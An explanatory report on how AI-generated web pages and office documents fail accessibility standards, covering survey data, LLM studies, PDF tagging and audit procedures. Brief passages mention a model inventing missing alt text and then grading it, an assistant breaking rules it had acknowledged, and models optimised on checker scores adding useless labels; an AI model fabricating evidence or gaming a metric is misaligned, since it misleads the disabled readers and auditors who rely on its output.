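Every February, WebAIM runs WAVE on the home pages of the million most popular websites, a list it takes from a ranking called Tranco. In 2026 the results got worse:

| Survey | Home pages with a detected WCAG failure | Errors per page |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 |

The error counts come from WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* and, for 2024, from WeAreDevelopers' *The State of Accessibility on the Web in 2025* (2025).

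Gullo (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It*, blames AI for a setback that he says wiped out six years of slow progress. His own figures show that it undid one year of progress, since the share of pages that fail was the same in 2026 as in 2024. That share was 98.1% in 2020, according to McSaveney (2026), in *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build*, so most of the improvement since then remains. The setback was still large relative to the few pages that pass, whose share fell by about a fifth, from 5.2% to 4.1%.

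WebAIM was more careful about the cause, writing that the trends "likely reflect" greater reliance on third-party code and on "automated or AI-assisted coding practices". Its survey of a million home pages leaves little doubt that the number of detectable faults rose. But the survey doesn't record who or what wrote each page, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes during the year.

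Larger pages may instead explain the rise in errors. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* reports that home pages grew by 22.5%, to an average of 1,437 elements. Errors per page grew more slowly, so there were fewer errors per element than before. AI could also have caused the growth in page size, because generated code takes little effort to add. ARIA use rose by 27% in a year, and home pages with ARIA averaged 59 errors, compared with 42 for those without it. McSaveney notes that WebAIM warns against concluding that ARIA causes the errors, since pages that use it are also more complex.

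AI may well have contributed to the rise, since the timing fits and there is a plausible mechanism. In a survey by Level Access, which sells accessibility testing tools, 51% of the professionals who used AI said it had sped up development, but only 30% said it had sped up testing. Faults could then reach the public faster than anyone finds them. The comparisons above give little support to the simpler argument that models write worse code than people. Nobody can tell from this survey whether AI caused most of the rise or hardly any of it. To measure AI's share, researchers would have to compare sites rebuilt with AI against similar sites rebuilt without it, using the same checker before and after.

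### Labels that exist but mislead

If the alt text on the job-fair map were "image", the page would pass every rule in the example, because the checker can establish that the text exists but not that it describes anything. In *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs*, Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026) looked for such labels in 300 pages written by Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. They used the same three models as graders and reported 541 labels that passed the automated checks but gave the user little information. More than half were generic button labels, such as "Submit", or vague link text, such as "Read more".

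To test whether the graders could be trusted, the researchers made 721 altered copies of the pages, each with one label replaced by a bad one, and recorded every change. This is a good positive control because it covers six kinds of fault and shows which kinds the graders miss. Gemini found 92% of the planted faults, Claude 84% and GPT-4o 80%. Together they caught 95% of the bad alt text but only 68% of the headings that didn't match the text below them. GPT-4o missed about half of those headings.

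The study is less convincing about how common misleading labels are. It gives no false-alarm rate, so readers can't apply the correction for a biased grader, and some of the 541 labels may be fine. The other totals also don't match 541. The counts by type add up to 1,086, about twice as many, perhaps because several graders flagged the same label. The averages per model are 0.3 faults per page for Claude, 1.5 for Gemini and 1.8 for GPT-4o, which imply about 360 faults if each model wrote 100 pages.

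People don't agree about these labels either. Four accessibility researchers judged 324 elements from nine of the pages, and their average kappa was about 0.24. They disagreed over cases such as whether "Submit" is clear enough on a page with only one form. WCAG itself allows some latitude, since its level A rule on links accepts a vague link if the surrounding sentence explains where it goes. The graders agreed with the researchers about as poorly as the researchers agreed with each other.

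An auditor can still use an AI grader to list suspicious labels, provided a person then reads them. The auditor needs to test labels with disabled people to find out whether they help someone complete a task.

### Where the faults come from

The usual explanation is that models learn from existing web pages, nearly all of which have faults. Gullo argues this, as does the web developer Gustafson in *Identifying Accessibility Data Gaps in CodeGen Models*. Gustafson found that a model's code resembled the work of someone who knew about accessibility but wasn't sure how to implement it.

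This can't be the whole explanation, because the models don't reproduce the web's faults in the same proportions. More than half of the home pages in WebAIM's 2026 survey had an image without alt text. In Microsoft's test, where eight models wrote 1,280 samples with no accessibility guidance, only 2 of about 600 axe-core failures were missing alt text, and 89% were low contrast. Generated samples may contain fewer images, which would explain some of the difference. Contrast may also be harder for a model because the text and background colors are often set in different parts of the code, and the model usually writes both without seeing the rendered page.

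AIMAC's second explanation is that models face a trade-off between beauty and accessibility as they get better at visual design. Some of its results fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did worse than the older and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AIMAC also criticizes Anthropic's published design guidance for Claude, which is mostly about appearance and barely mentions accessibility. But GPT 5.2 Pro, another expensive flagship, came first, so developers can avoid the trade-off if it exists. A direct test would compare the same model before and after training aimed at visual design.

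The third cause is that people don't ask for accessibility. Someone who knows nothing about screen readers will request "a modern page for our job fair" and get the model's default version of one. This explanation is the easiest to test because an auditor only has to change the prompt.

### What happens when the prompt asks for accessibility

AudioEye, a company that sells accessibility software and services, explicitly asked five coding tools, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Lovable, to build a news site, an online store and a financial services site that met WCAG. According to *Study: AI coding tools do not write accessible code*, published through the news service Stacker in October 2026, their output did not meet basic accessibility standards.

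AudioEye benefits from that conclusion. Barton (2026), the company's vice president of corporate communications, had argued in April in *Why LLMs Can't Make Your Site Accessible* that AI-assisted development was making the web less accessible, and the page also advertises AudioEye's fault detection. The finding is still believable, since hardly any web page passes a full check. But the request may still have had an effect even if the sites failed a strict standard. Measuring that effect requires the same tools, the same sites and a second brief that doesn't mention WCAG.

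Suh and colleagues made that comparison in 2025 and found that asking didn't help with the two models they tested. The table gives the average share of elements with a fault.

| Instructions | GPT-4o, IBM checker | Qwen, IBM checker | GPT-4o, QualWeb | Qwen, QualWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of accessibility | 34.7% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 11.3% |
| Told to follow WCAG | 38.6% | 37.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% |
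| Given rules with examples | 44.9% | 44.4% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Told to review its own code | 38.1% | 42.3% | 11.2% | 12.2% |
| Given a report of specific faults | 29.2% | 30.0% | 11.2% | 10.7% |

The researchers found that general instructions led the models to scatter accessibility attributes through the code, where some conflicted with what was already there. The last row shows the researchers' own method, in which a second model inspected the code against a checker's rules and wrote a report, and the first model fixed only the faults in that report, for up to three rounds. They used one checker's rules for the report and the other checker for the score, so that the method wasn't scored on the same rules it had been given. The method clearly helped on IBM's checker. On QualWeb, it helped Qwen slightly and left GPT-4o a little worse than with no instructions.

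In Microsoft's newer test, models did much better when asked to make their output accessible. Eight models each built 32 small pages and components, such as a shopping home page and a group of checkboxes, five times each. A sample passed only if it had no faults under a selected set of axe-core rules and passed extra tests written for that task. The extra tests cover behavior that axe-core doesn't check, such as whether pressing the space bar ticks a checkbox.

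| Guidance | Samples that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Minimal instructions | 37% |
| Basic instructions | 60% |
| Accessibility skill | 82% |
| Skill, then a review | 86% |

A skill is a folder of plain-language guidance that a coding agent opens when a task calls for it, according to the accessibility consultancy Intopia. With the skill and the review, the models processed more than five times as much text per sample as without guidance. The review alone roughly doubled the amount of text, with a gain of four percentage points.

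The two studies probably disagree because their models and tasks differ. Microsoft's models are at least a year newer and wrote complete components, whereas Suh and colleagues' models rebuilt fragments of pages without being given the whole pages. Microsoft's gains may also come partly from guidance that covers the same faults as the tests. Scoring Microsoft's samples with a second checker, as Suh and colleagues did with theirs, would show how much of the improvement remains.

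The most recent results, which Intopia published on December 3, 2026, look far better than Microsoft's. Without guidance, Claude Fable 5.2 met 98.8% of the criteria and GPT-6 Luna, the weakest performer, met 88.5%. With Intopia's skill, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 100% and GPT-6 Luna reached 99%. However, Intopia was testing its own product, and only on the simplest components.

Scores also depend on what is counted. Microsoft reports the share of samples with no faults, while Intopia reports the share of individual criteria met. If 200 criteria applied to a page and failures were independent, a model that met 98.8% of them would write a faultless page only about 9% of the time. A vendor could therefore advertise a score of 98.8% for a tool whose pages nearly always need fixing.

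In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*, Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026) asked the model Kimi K2.5 to repair pages with known faults, then used axe-core to count the faults that remained. The average number of faults per file fell from 3.98 to 1.7, but the model fully repaired fewer than 26% of the files, and about 30% of its patches changed the page's structure. Letting the model work in repeated rounds raised the cost by 52% and didn't improve the result.

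The same study found that the model was poor at spotting layout faults, a group that includes contrast. This may be partly because the researchers removed the style sections, which held many of the colors, before showing the pages to the model.

Calò and colleagues point out a risk in using checker results as feedback. Rewarding a model for a better axe-core score encourages it to add alt text but does little to encourage useful alt text. The score would then improve without helping screen reader users, so anyone who trains or prompts a model this way needs a separate test of whether the labels are meaningful.

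Coding assistants also don't reliably follow instructions over a long job. In *AI Can Write Accessible Code. Can You Trust It?*, Steenhout (2026), an accessibility specialist, describes an assistant that acknowledged his accessibility rules, explained why they mattered and then broke them. He sometimes needed eight or nine rounds of corrections. This is one critic's experience and gives no failure rate, but it matches Microsoft's finding that about one sample in seven failed even with a skill and a review. The employment office should therefore run the checker on the final version of its page, after all repairs are made, and then have someone fill in the registration form using only the keyboard.

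## How chatbot-made documents come out inaccessible, and how to test one

The employment office may want a PDF instead of a web page, for example a report on the job fair to print and email. A PDF mainly describes where to put marks on a page. Its basic commands choose a font, move to a position and draw some characters, so a heading is just larger text. A tagged PDF also records what each piece of text is. Here is the same title twice, first without a tag and then with one:

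```
BT /F1 20 Tf 72 720 Td (Job fair report) Tj ET

/H1 <</MCID 0>> BDC
BT /F1 20 Tf 72 720 Td (Job fair report) Tj ET
EMC
```

Both versions draw the title in 20-point type at the same position. The tagged version also labels it as a top-level heading and gives it a number that the file's tag tree uses to refer to it. The tree lists the headings, paragraphs, tables and figures in the order in which a screen reader should present them. An accessible PDF also needs details such as alt text for figures and header cells for tables, as Mowar, Steinfeld and Bigham (2026) explain in *iTagPDF*, a study of automatic tagging. Without the tree, the screen reader has to guess the structure from the layout, and may read straight across two columns or present a table as a string of unconnected numbers.

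### From request to finished file

If the office asks ChatGPT for a two-page PDF report with an attendance chart and a table of employers, the assistant typically works in four steps.

1. The model drafts the text and writes a short program to build the file.
2. The program calls a software library, which places the letters, table lines and chart at set positions.
3. Another tool turns each finished page into a picture.
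4. The model inspects the pictures, corrects what looks wrong and repeats the process.

OpenAI's instructions for this work became public in December 2025, when Elias Judin, a user, shared them. The software developer Simon Willison then obtained the folder containing them by asking ChatGPT for a copy. Willison (2025) shows in *OpenAI are quietly adopting skills, now available in ChatGPT and Codex CLI* that the instructions named ReportLab, a Python library, as the primary tool for making PDFs. They also told the model to inspect an image of every page before continuing.

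Willison tested the feature by asking ChatGPT for a report on the kākāpō, a New Zealand parrot, which took just over eleven minutes to produce. ChatGPT detected black blocks where the font lacked letters with lines over them, as in "kākāpō", and switched to another font. The visual check can therefore catch faults that are visible on the page.

A newer version of the instructions depends less on ReportLab. In April, gokaybiz (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, posted a copy as *Openai's pdf skill*. It tells the model to write text-heavy documents in Word format and convert them to PDF, to build slide-like ones in PowerPoint, and to use ReportLab for files that a program generates. The Word instructions include a script that audits accessibility and can make simple fixes to table headers and alt text. But the script is part of a separate task for when someone needs an audit, and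 the normal workflow ends when the pictures of the pages pass inspection.

*PDF Skill*, a fuller copy of the PDF instructions, includes checks on cell padding, line spacing, color and much else, but its main file has none for tags. Both are users' copies, so OpenAI may have changed the instructions since. OpenAI publishes a simpler version, *Skills pdf*, for its coding tool, Codex. It says to create new PDFs with ReportLab and to deliver nothing until the pictures show no visual or formatting defects. A September 2026 copy of OpenAI's *pdf skill* still named ReportLab and visual checks.

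Anthropic's Claude has similar folders of instructions for PDF, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, which Willison (2025) described in *simonw/claude-skills*. They also use ReportLab to create PDFs, according to Claude World's *Anthropic Official Skills*, a third-party guide.

### Can ReportLab write tags?

ReportLab can produce tagged PDFs, but perhaps only for paying customers. In *Add a disclaimer about PDF accessibility issues in docs*, a request to the developers of the web framework Django, Colas reports that ReportLab's documentation limits tagged PDFs to the paid edition. ReportLab's working examples include *RML Example 58*, which tags paragraphs, lists, a table and an image, but the company distributes these examples with its commercial package.

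It is less clear whether the current free edition can write tags. In April, ReportLab (2026) announced version 4.5.0 as a joint release of the commercial and free packages and listed several tagging fixes, but didn't say which of the two packages can write tags. The ReportLab page for the free edition, now at version 5.0.0, doesn't mention tagging. An auditor can settle the question for a particular chatbot by checking one of its files for tags.

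Even with the feature, good accessibility would be "up to the developer using it", as ReportLab's *RML Example 55* says, and here the developer is a language model with a long list of instructions about appearance. ReportLab also doubts that any report generator achieves perfect compliance automatically. The company has an interest in saying so, but the point about the developer applies to any library that places text by coordinates.

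### Why the pictures look fine

The tagged and untagged titles above look identical when rendered, so a model that inspects only the image can catch a clipped heading but cannot detect that a page has no headings in its code.

In *Benchmarking PDF Accessibility Evaluation*, Kumar, Padath and Wang (2025) tested language models as PDF checkers. They gave the models pictures of a document's pages without its tags and asked whether the tagging was good. The correct answer was "cannot tell", and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o gave it every time. Models can therefore recognize that a picture isn't enough to judge tags when someone asks about them, but the published ChatGPT workflow only asks how the page looks.

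A basic check would take almost no effort. OpenAI's instructions call for making the pictures with Poppler, a free set of PDF tools that includes pdfinfo, a command that reports whether a file is tagged. Running pdfinfo before delivery would catch a file with no tags, but not one with bad tags.

### Word files and slides

Word and PowerPoint files have a place for structure, but a program can leave it empty. A Word file is really a compressed folder of text files, so an auditor can search it with a script. skills.sh's *office remediation*, a guide for coding agents, lists where to look:

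| What people see | What a screen reader needs | Where Word stores it |
|---|---|---|
| A large bold line | A heading style | `w:pStyle`, for example `Heading1` |
| A chart | Alt text | `descr`, on the image |
| A shaded top row | A marked header row | `w:tblHeader` |
| A title on page 1 | A title in the file's properties | `dc:title` |
| Text in Spanish | The document's language | `w:themeFontLang` |

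OpenAI's Word instructions, copied in Open Skill Index's *Skills doc*, recommend a library that can apply proper heading styles. The library can also make an ordinary paragraph large and bold, and the instructions' final inspection would accept either. A screen reader user who asked for the headings in the bold version would get an empty list. Lists have the same problem if the program types a dash at the start of each line, which is why the University of Arizona's *Microsoft Word Accessibility Checklist* (2026) calls for built-in lists as well as built-in headings.

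Tables and language settings cause problems that are hard to guess by looking at the page. If the employers table has no header cells, a screen reader user who moves to the "14" hears the number but not that it means jobs offered. If the file wrongly gives its language as English, the screen reader may read Spanish text with English pronunciation.

Word's built-in accessibility checker may flag a document that has no headings, but it doesn't flag an illogical heading structure, according to Orbis Cascade Alliance's *Core Concepts in Word Processing Documents*. A document with a heading style on every paragraph could therefore pass.

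Slides add the problem of reading order. A screen reader generally reads the boxes on a slide in the order the file stores them, which is usually the order the program added them. If the program adds three boxes of figures, then a chart, then the title, a blind jobseeker hears the title last, even though it appears at the top of the slide. Charts in slides also need alt text, particularly if the program inserts them as pictures, because a picture doesn't contain the numbers behind the bars.

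A PDF made from one of these files keeps that file's faults. If the Word file has a bold paragraph where a heading should be, the export will at best tag it as a paragraph.

### Routes that keep the structure

Mowar and colleagues attribute the difficulty of repairing PDFs to information that the author's software discards. The source of a research paper marks which lines are section headings, but the software drops those labels when it draws the page, so someone has to work them out again from the drawn page. A chatbot is well placed to avoid this because the model has to determine what the headings are before it writes code to draw them.

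The simplest way to keep the structure is to deliver a web page. HTML has elements for headings, lists and table headers, and its text reflows when a reader enlarges it. ReportLab, whose business is PDFs, says disabled readers are often much happier with an alternative such as a web page. Generated pages have faults too, but checkers such as axe-core find many of them with little effort. If the office also needs a PDF, some software can convert the page to a tagged one. A Django developer who answered Colas suggested WeasyPrint for this.

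A properly styled Word file also works if the export includes the tags. Word includes them when the "Document structure tags for accessibility" option is on, which the Arizona checklist tells authors to check. Google Docs has also added tags to its PDFs since a rollout that began in December 2024, according to *Google Docs Adds PDF Accessibility Tagging*. For ChatGPT's newer Word-to-PDF route, the conversion script's settings matter as much as the styles in the Word file, so auditors should test both files.

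LaTeX, the typesetting system that many scientists use, was until recently the worst of the common options for accessibility. Mowar and colleagues cite two studies in which Word produced the most accessible research papers and LaTeX the least. LaTeX Project (2026) announced in March that LaTeX can now automatically generate accessible PDFs, including ones with mathematics. About 1,000 of its add-on packages work with tagging, according to LaTeX Project's *Publications by topic*, and volunteers are still adapting others. In January 2026, the online editor Overleaf added a note to its *An introduction to tagged PDF files* (2020) saying that its users can now make PDFs that meet WCAG 2.1 AA.

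The author, or the model, still has to supply what the software can't infer. The *Digital Accessibility LaTeX Syllabus* gives the code for both of the difficult items in the job-fair report. Adapted to its chart and table, the code is:

```latex
\includegraphics[alt={Attendance rose from 310 in 2024
  to 540 in 2026}]{chart.pdf}

\tagpdfsetup{table/header-rows={1}}
```

The second command marks the first row of the next table as headers. Both add information that doesn't appear on the page.

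Quarto, a publishing tool that can use LaTeX, can test a PDF for accessibility as part of producing it. In version 1.9, an author can name an accessibility standard in one line of settings, according to Quarto's *PDF Accessibility and Standards* (2026). Quarto then produces the PDF to that standard and runs a validator on the result. A chatbot could do the same and check the validator's report alongside the pictures.

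### What PDF/UA and the Matterhorn Protocol require

PDF/UA, or ISO 14289, is the international standard for accessible PDFs. Its first part, PDF/UA-1, applies to older PDF versions, and its second, PDF/UA-2, applies to PDF 2.0. The LaTeX Project says PDF/UA-1 can't represent mathematics properly and recommends PDF/UA-2 for documents that contain it.

The Matterhorn Protocol turns the standard into a list of conditions to test. PAC's *AI-assisted checks*, from the makers of the PDF Accessibility Checker (PAC), counts 31 checks with 136 conditions, of which 41 require human judgment. The division is easiest to see in the job-fair report:

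| Part of the report | Software can check that | A person must judge whether |
|---|---|---|
| Title | the file has one | it identifies this report |
| Headings | the levels don't skip from 1 to 3 | each tagged line really is a heading |
| Chart | it has alt text | the text conveys what the chart shows |
| Table | some cells have header tags | they are the right cells |
| Reading order | all content is in the tree or marked as decoration | the order makes sense |
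| Language | the file declares one | it matches the text |

PAC is free and also tests against WCAG 2.2 AA, according to PAC's *Introducing PDF Accessibility Checker 2026*. Its technical tests follow version 2.1 because its makers consider the changes in 2.2 irrelevant to PDFs. The tests therefore cover the version that the US rules for state and local governments require.

The 2026 edition of PAC automates some of the human work. A small AI model, trained on accessible PDFs, detects headings, lists, tables and other areas and compares them with the file's tags. If it detects a heading that is tagged as a paragraph, PAC reports an error or a warning, depending on the model's confidence. PAC's makers give no error rate for these results, so the results are best used as a list of places to check. PAC still doesn't assess alt text or reading order.

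Checkers can also give different results for the same file. PDF/UA allows table cells that span several rows or columns, but Adobe Acrobat reports such tables as errors, according to Oracle's *Generate Accessible PDF Output*. Acrobat also flags long documents without bookmarks, which PDF/UA doesn't require. An audit should therefore name the checker, its version and the standard.

### Testing the two-page report

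The auditor starts by saving the original file, because resaving it in another program can change the tags. The auditor also records the prompt, product, date and any code the chatbot displayed. The test has five steps.

1. Look for tags, either in the document properties of a PDF program or with pdfinfo. An untagged file has already failed, and there is no tag order to read.
2. Run PAC or veraPDF, a free validator, and keep the full report.
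3. Open the tag tree next to the page and read it from top to bottom.
4. Read the chart's alt text without looking at the chart, and write down what it says happened. Then compare that with the chart.
5. Listen to the report with a screen reader. List the headings, find one employer's row in the table and check that the software announces the column names.

For the job-fair report, the tree in step 3 should look roughly like this:

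```
H1       Job fair report
P        Opening paragraph
H2       Attendance
Figure   Bar chart, with alt text
Caption  Attendance by year
H2       Employers
Table
  TR     TH Employer   TH Sector   TH Jobs offered
  TR     TD ...        TD ...      TD ...
```

The employer names could also be row headers. Page numbers and ruled lines should be marked as artifacts so that screen readers skip them. In step 4, the description "Bar chart" would pass the software's check but give the reader no information about attendance. Checking a longer description for accuracy takes more care, and disabled testers should help judge whether it is useful.

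Kumar and colleagues automated step 5 for their study by recording a screen reader as it read each document and converting the audio to text. The transcripts included cues such as "Heading Level 2" but were often noisy or incomplete. Listening to the screen reader directly is easier for a two-page document.

Each item should get one of the four labels that Kumar and colleagues took from W3C guidance: passed, failed, not present or cannot tell. A single pass mark would hide useful differences. If the chatbot left out the chart, the alt text gets "not present", and the missing chart counts as a failure to follow the request. If the auditor has only a printed copy, the tagging gets "cannot tell".

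The procedure also needs a positive control, a file with known faults. The auditor can make one from a good report by deleting the alt text, moving one paragraph to the wrong place in the tree and turning one heading into a paragraph. Software should catch the missing alt text. If the person reading the tree misses the other two faults, a clean result on the chatbot's file is only weak evidence that the file is accessible.

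### Language models as PDF checkers

Reading tag trees is slow. Kumar and colleagues tested how well a language model can do it instead. They chose 35 scholarly papers, five for each of seven criteria, and edited them to produce versions that fit each label. An accessibility specialist reviewed the versions and their labels. Three of the criteria apply to every document, so they could not have "not present" versions, which left 125 test cases.

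For each case, a model received pictures of the pages together with extracted information such as the tag tree, link data or color values. The researchers withheld the extracted information in the "cannot tell" cases. They ran every test three times, using models available in February 2025. The table gives average accuracy:

| Criterion | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 3.2 |
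|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text quality | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Semantic tagging | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Reading order | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Table structure | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Hyperlinks | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Color contrast | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Font readability | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
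| Average | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

GPT-4 Turbo's lead over GPT-4o is too small to mean much. Its average would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points even if the 125 cases were independent, which they aren't, because they are variants of only 35 papers. Llama 3.2's reading-order score is worse than it looks, because giving every document the same label would have scored 0.33.

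GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each scored exactly 0.50 in the alt text row, but the result is more encouraging than it looks. They labeled every case correctly when there was alt text to judge and every case incorrectly when there was none. They marked documents without images as failures. When the researchers withheld the alt text, Claude often invented some and then graded it. An ordinary script can check whether an image and its alt text exist, so an auditor could use one to select the cases and ask the model only about quality. However, the researchers tested each model on only ten such cases, so a model with a substantial error rate could still have scored perfectly on them.

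Longer documents are also more likely to be failed wrongly, because the researchers fed the models one page at a time and failed the whole document if any page failed. If a model wrongly fails 3% of good pages and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly fail about 6% of good two-page reports but 35% of good 14-page papers. Auditors should therefore look at the pages a model flagged instead of relying on its verdict for the document.

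Newer models would probably do better, but this study can't show by how much. Its design is still useful, particularly the "cannot tell" cases, because an AI grader that invents missing evidence will produce confident results for any file.

### Repairing files automatically

Software can also add tags to a finished PDF. In *PDF Accessibility Auto-Tag API*, Adobe, which sells such a service, calls automatic tagging "a good first step." Mowar and colleagues tried to improve on this with iTagPDF. Their system finds blocks on the page with image-recognition software, matches each block to the LaTeX code that produced it, and uses that code to correct the block's tag and its position in the reading order. OpenAI's GPT-4o resolves uncertain matches.

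The researchers measured three kinds of error:

box error rate = (missed + redundant + badly drawn boxes) / expected boxes

classification error rate = wrongly labeled tags / all tags

reading order error rate = misplaced tags / all tags

Suppose a tool puts 20 tags on the job-fair report. It misses a footnote, adds three redundant tags and draws one box that cuts off part of the chart, which makes five box errors. The expected number of tags is 20 + 1 − 3 = 18, so the box error rate is 5/18, or 28%. If two of the 20 tags have the wrong type and one is out of order, the type error rate is 10% and the order error rate is 5%. Since a wrongly tagged title counts no more than a wrongly tagged footnote, a document with a low error rate can still have a fault that stops someone from using it.

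On 40 research papers, iTagPDF's error rates were 4.7% for boxes, 4.0% for classification and 2.7% for reading order. The researchers then used 25 of the papers to compare it with Acrobat's automatic tagging and with the files the authors had submitted. The papers came from CHI, a computing conference that encourages authors to tag their PDFs, and ASSETS, a computing accessibility conference that requires it. The table shows the percentage correct.

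| Criterion | Acrobat | CHI authors | ASSETS authors | iTagPDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading order | 85.5 | 84.4 | 93.4 | 96.4 |
| Headings | 65.3 | 39.7 | 95.4 | 91.6 |
| Tables found | 73.9 | 81.3 | 59.4 | 89.8 |
| Table structure | 81.3 | 72.2 | 42.9 | 72.4 |
| Lists | 58.2 | 11.8 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Figures | 57.9 | 76.9 | 84.9 | 75.2 |
| Captions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.9 |

Mowar and colleagues conclude that iTagPDF already surpasses authors on many criteria. That is clearly true for CHI authors, but ASSETS authors tagged headings and figures better than iTagPDF did. Acrobat also did better on table structure, though the researchers checked that on only five papers. They graded their own system by hand and didn't assess the quality of its alt text, so the figures score doesn't mean that three-quarters of the descriptions were useful.

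Their summary scores also show that averages can mislead, because the ranking depends on how the average is calculated. On a simple average across criteria, the authors' files score higher than Acrobat's, 55.6% to 49.7%. On a "normalized" score, which apparently gives more weight to common elements, Acrobat's files score higher, 87.0% to 81.0%.

iTagPDF needs LaTeX source, so we don't know whether it would work as well on an office report. Its main lesson for chatbots is that tagging is much easier with access to the source. An assistant that has just written a report still has the source, so it would do better to produce tags from the start than to create an untagged file and repair it.

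### An audit of chatbot-made files

Kumar and colleagues and Mowar and colleagues both worked with research papers, so their results don't show how often a chatbot's files fail. The published instructions make missing tags likely when the model uses ReportLab, but they don't establish a failure rate either. To measure one, an auditor would collect files from the products people use.

A reasonable design starts with 100 different requests from ordinary office work, including reports, letters, forms and slides. The mix matters because ChatGPT, under its newer instructions, chooses software by document type, so 100 requests for text-heavy reports might never test ReportLab. Each product would receive two versions of every request, one plain and one asking for an accessible file, to show whether asking helps. Half of the requests should include a chart or a table, so that there are enough of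 both to judge.

Testing new requests is more informative than repeating the same one, because the same instructions and library will usually build the file each time. If 100 independent requests for a PDF produced no tagged files, the 3/n rule would put the true rate of tagged files below about 3%.

A script can then check every PDF for tags, a title, a language and alt text, and search the Word files for heading styles. It can also read each PDF's "Producer" field, which usually names the software that made the file. This would separate faults caused by ReportLab from those caused by a Word conversion. People would read the tag trees of a random sample of the tagged files, and two of them would judge the same subset to measure agreement. The audit should also record whether the chatbot described its file as accessible, since an office might publish the file because of that claim.

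The results need a human baseline, because people also make inaccessible PDFs. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of scholarly PDFs from 2014 to 2023 in which no more than 3.2% met all the tested criteria and about three-quarters met none. Scholarly PDFs are a weak comparison for office documents, though. A fairer baseline would be some of the same reports, made in Word by office staff, exported as they normally would and put through the same tests.

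## Checking image descriptions and testing with disabled people

The office's job-fair report contains a bar chart of attendance: 310 people in 2024, 420 in 2025 and 540 in 2026. Beside the bars is a small photo of a smiling visitor. Suppose the chatbot writes this alt text for the picture:

> A bar chart shows that job fair attendance rose from 310 in 2024 to 450 in 2026. Beside it, a young Hispanic woman smiles, delighted with her new job.

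Suppose a model swaps two digits and writes alt text saying that attendance rose from 310 to 450, when the chart's last bar is labeled 540. An automated checker would accept this because the alt text exists. A sighted reader might notice the mismatch. A blind reader hears a fluent sentence with a plausible number, and can't catch the error from the file alone unless something else in it conflicts with that number. For example, if the report also says that attendance grew by 74%, a careful listener could work out that a rise from 310 to 450 is only 45%.

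### Scoring a description

To score the alt text, the auditor needs the spreadsheet behind the chart and a list, written beforehand, of what the reader should learn from the chart. Here the list has four facts: the direction of change and the attendance in each of the three years.

| Criterion | How to mark it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True | Compare each claim about the chart with the data | 4 of 5 claims are true, but the 2026 figure is wrong |
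| Complete for the purpose | Count the listed facts that it gives correctly | 2 of 4, because 2025 is missing and 2026 is wrong |
| Free of guesses about identity | Flag any age, gender, ethnicity or disability that the source doesn't state | Fail: "young", "Hispanic" and "woman" are guesses |
| Brief | Look for words that the reader could do without | Fail: the second sentence adds nothing about attendance |

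Averaging the marks would hide the main fault. A description with four true claims out of five would score 80%, even though the false claim is the figure a reader is most likely to repeat. A simple rule is to fail any description that gets a listed fact wrong, whatever its other marks. An omission matters less if the surrounding text supplies the missing fact.

A description can mention what is visible, such as a smile or a white cane, and it can state someone's identity if the source does. Guesses about identity are often wrong. Participants in *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) found that Be My AI, an app that describes photos for blind people, misidentified people's age or gender. A phrase like "delighted with her new job" is also a guess, about the person's life rather than her identity, and the auditor should count it as an unsupported claim.

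A better version would be "Bar chart of job fair attendance: 310 in 2024, 420 in 2025 and 540 in 2026", with the photo treated as decoration. If the same photo illustrated an article about what to wear to an interview, the visitor's clothes would go on the list instead. *CANVAS* (2026), a study of art descriptions, summarizes earlier research that found the information blind people want depends on the situation and on where the image comes from.

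### Errors that blind users meet

Disabled researchers described the problem of checking AI output soon after ChatGPT appeared. For *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility* (Glazko, Yamagami and colleagues, 2023), seven University of Washington researchers with and without disabilities recorded their own use of AI tools for three months, then combined their notes into short accounts under invented names.

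"Mia", who has brain fog from a chronic illness, asked ChatPDF to summarize a paper. The summary reduced a nuanced argument to the suggestion that designers consult caregivers instead of chronically ill people, an ableist idea that the paper didn't support. Mia caught the error only because they already knew the paper well. "Jay", a blind software developer, got code for a stock-trading app that seemed correct, but he had no way to check the layout. When he used another tool to make a graph, a colleague told him it made no sense. AI did better at formatting references, mainly because checking a reference took less effort than writing one. Notes from seven people can't establish an error rate. The tools have changed since 2023, but Jay would still need a way to check a layout he can't see.

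The American Foundation for the Blind has since measured such experiences. Between July and October 2025, it surveyed 1,735 US adults who used AI, 1,070 of whom were disabled. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analyzed the answers of the 622 who used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud. Of these, 290 were blind or had low vision, 168 were sighted people with other disabilities, and 164 had no disability.

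Of the blind and low-vision users, 51% relied on AI descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. Among the blind and low-vision users, 93% used the tools to read text, and more than three-quarters used them for photos, for scenes and for details such as what is in a can. Across all groups, 57% called the descriptions mostly accurate, 29% somewhat accurate and 8% extremely accurate.

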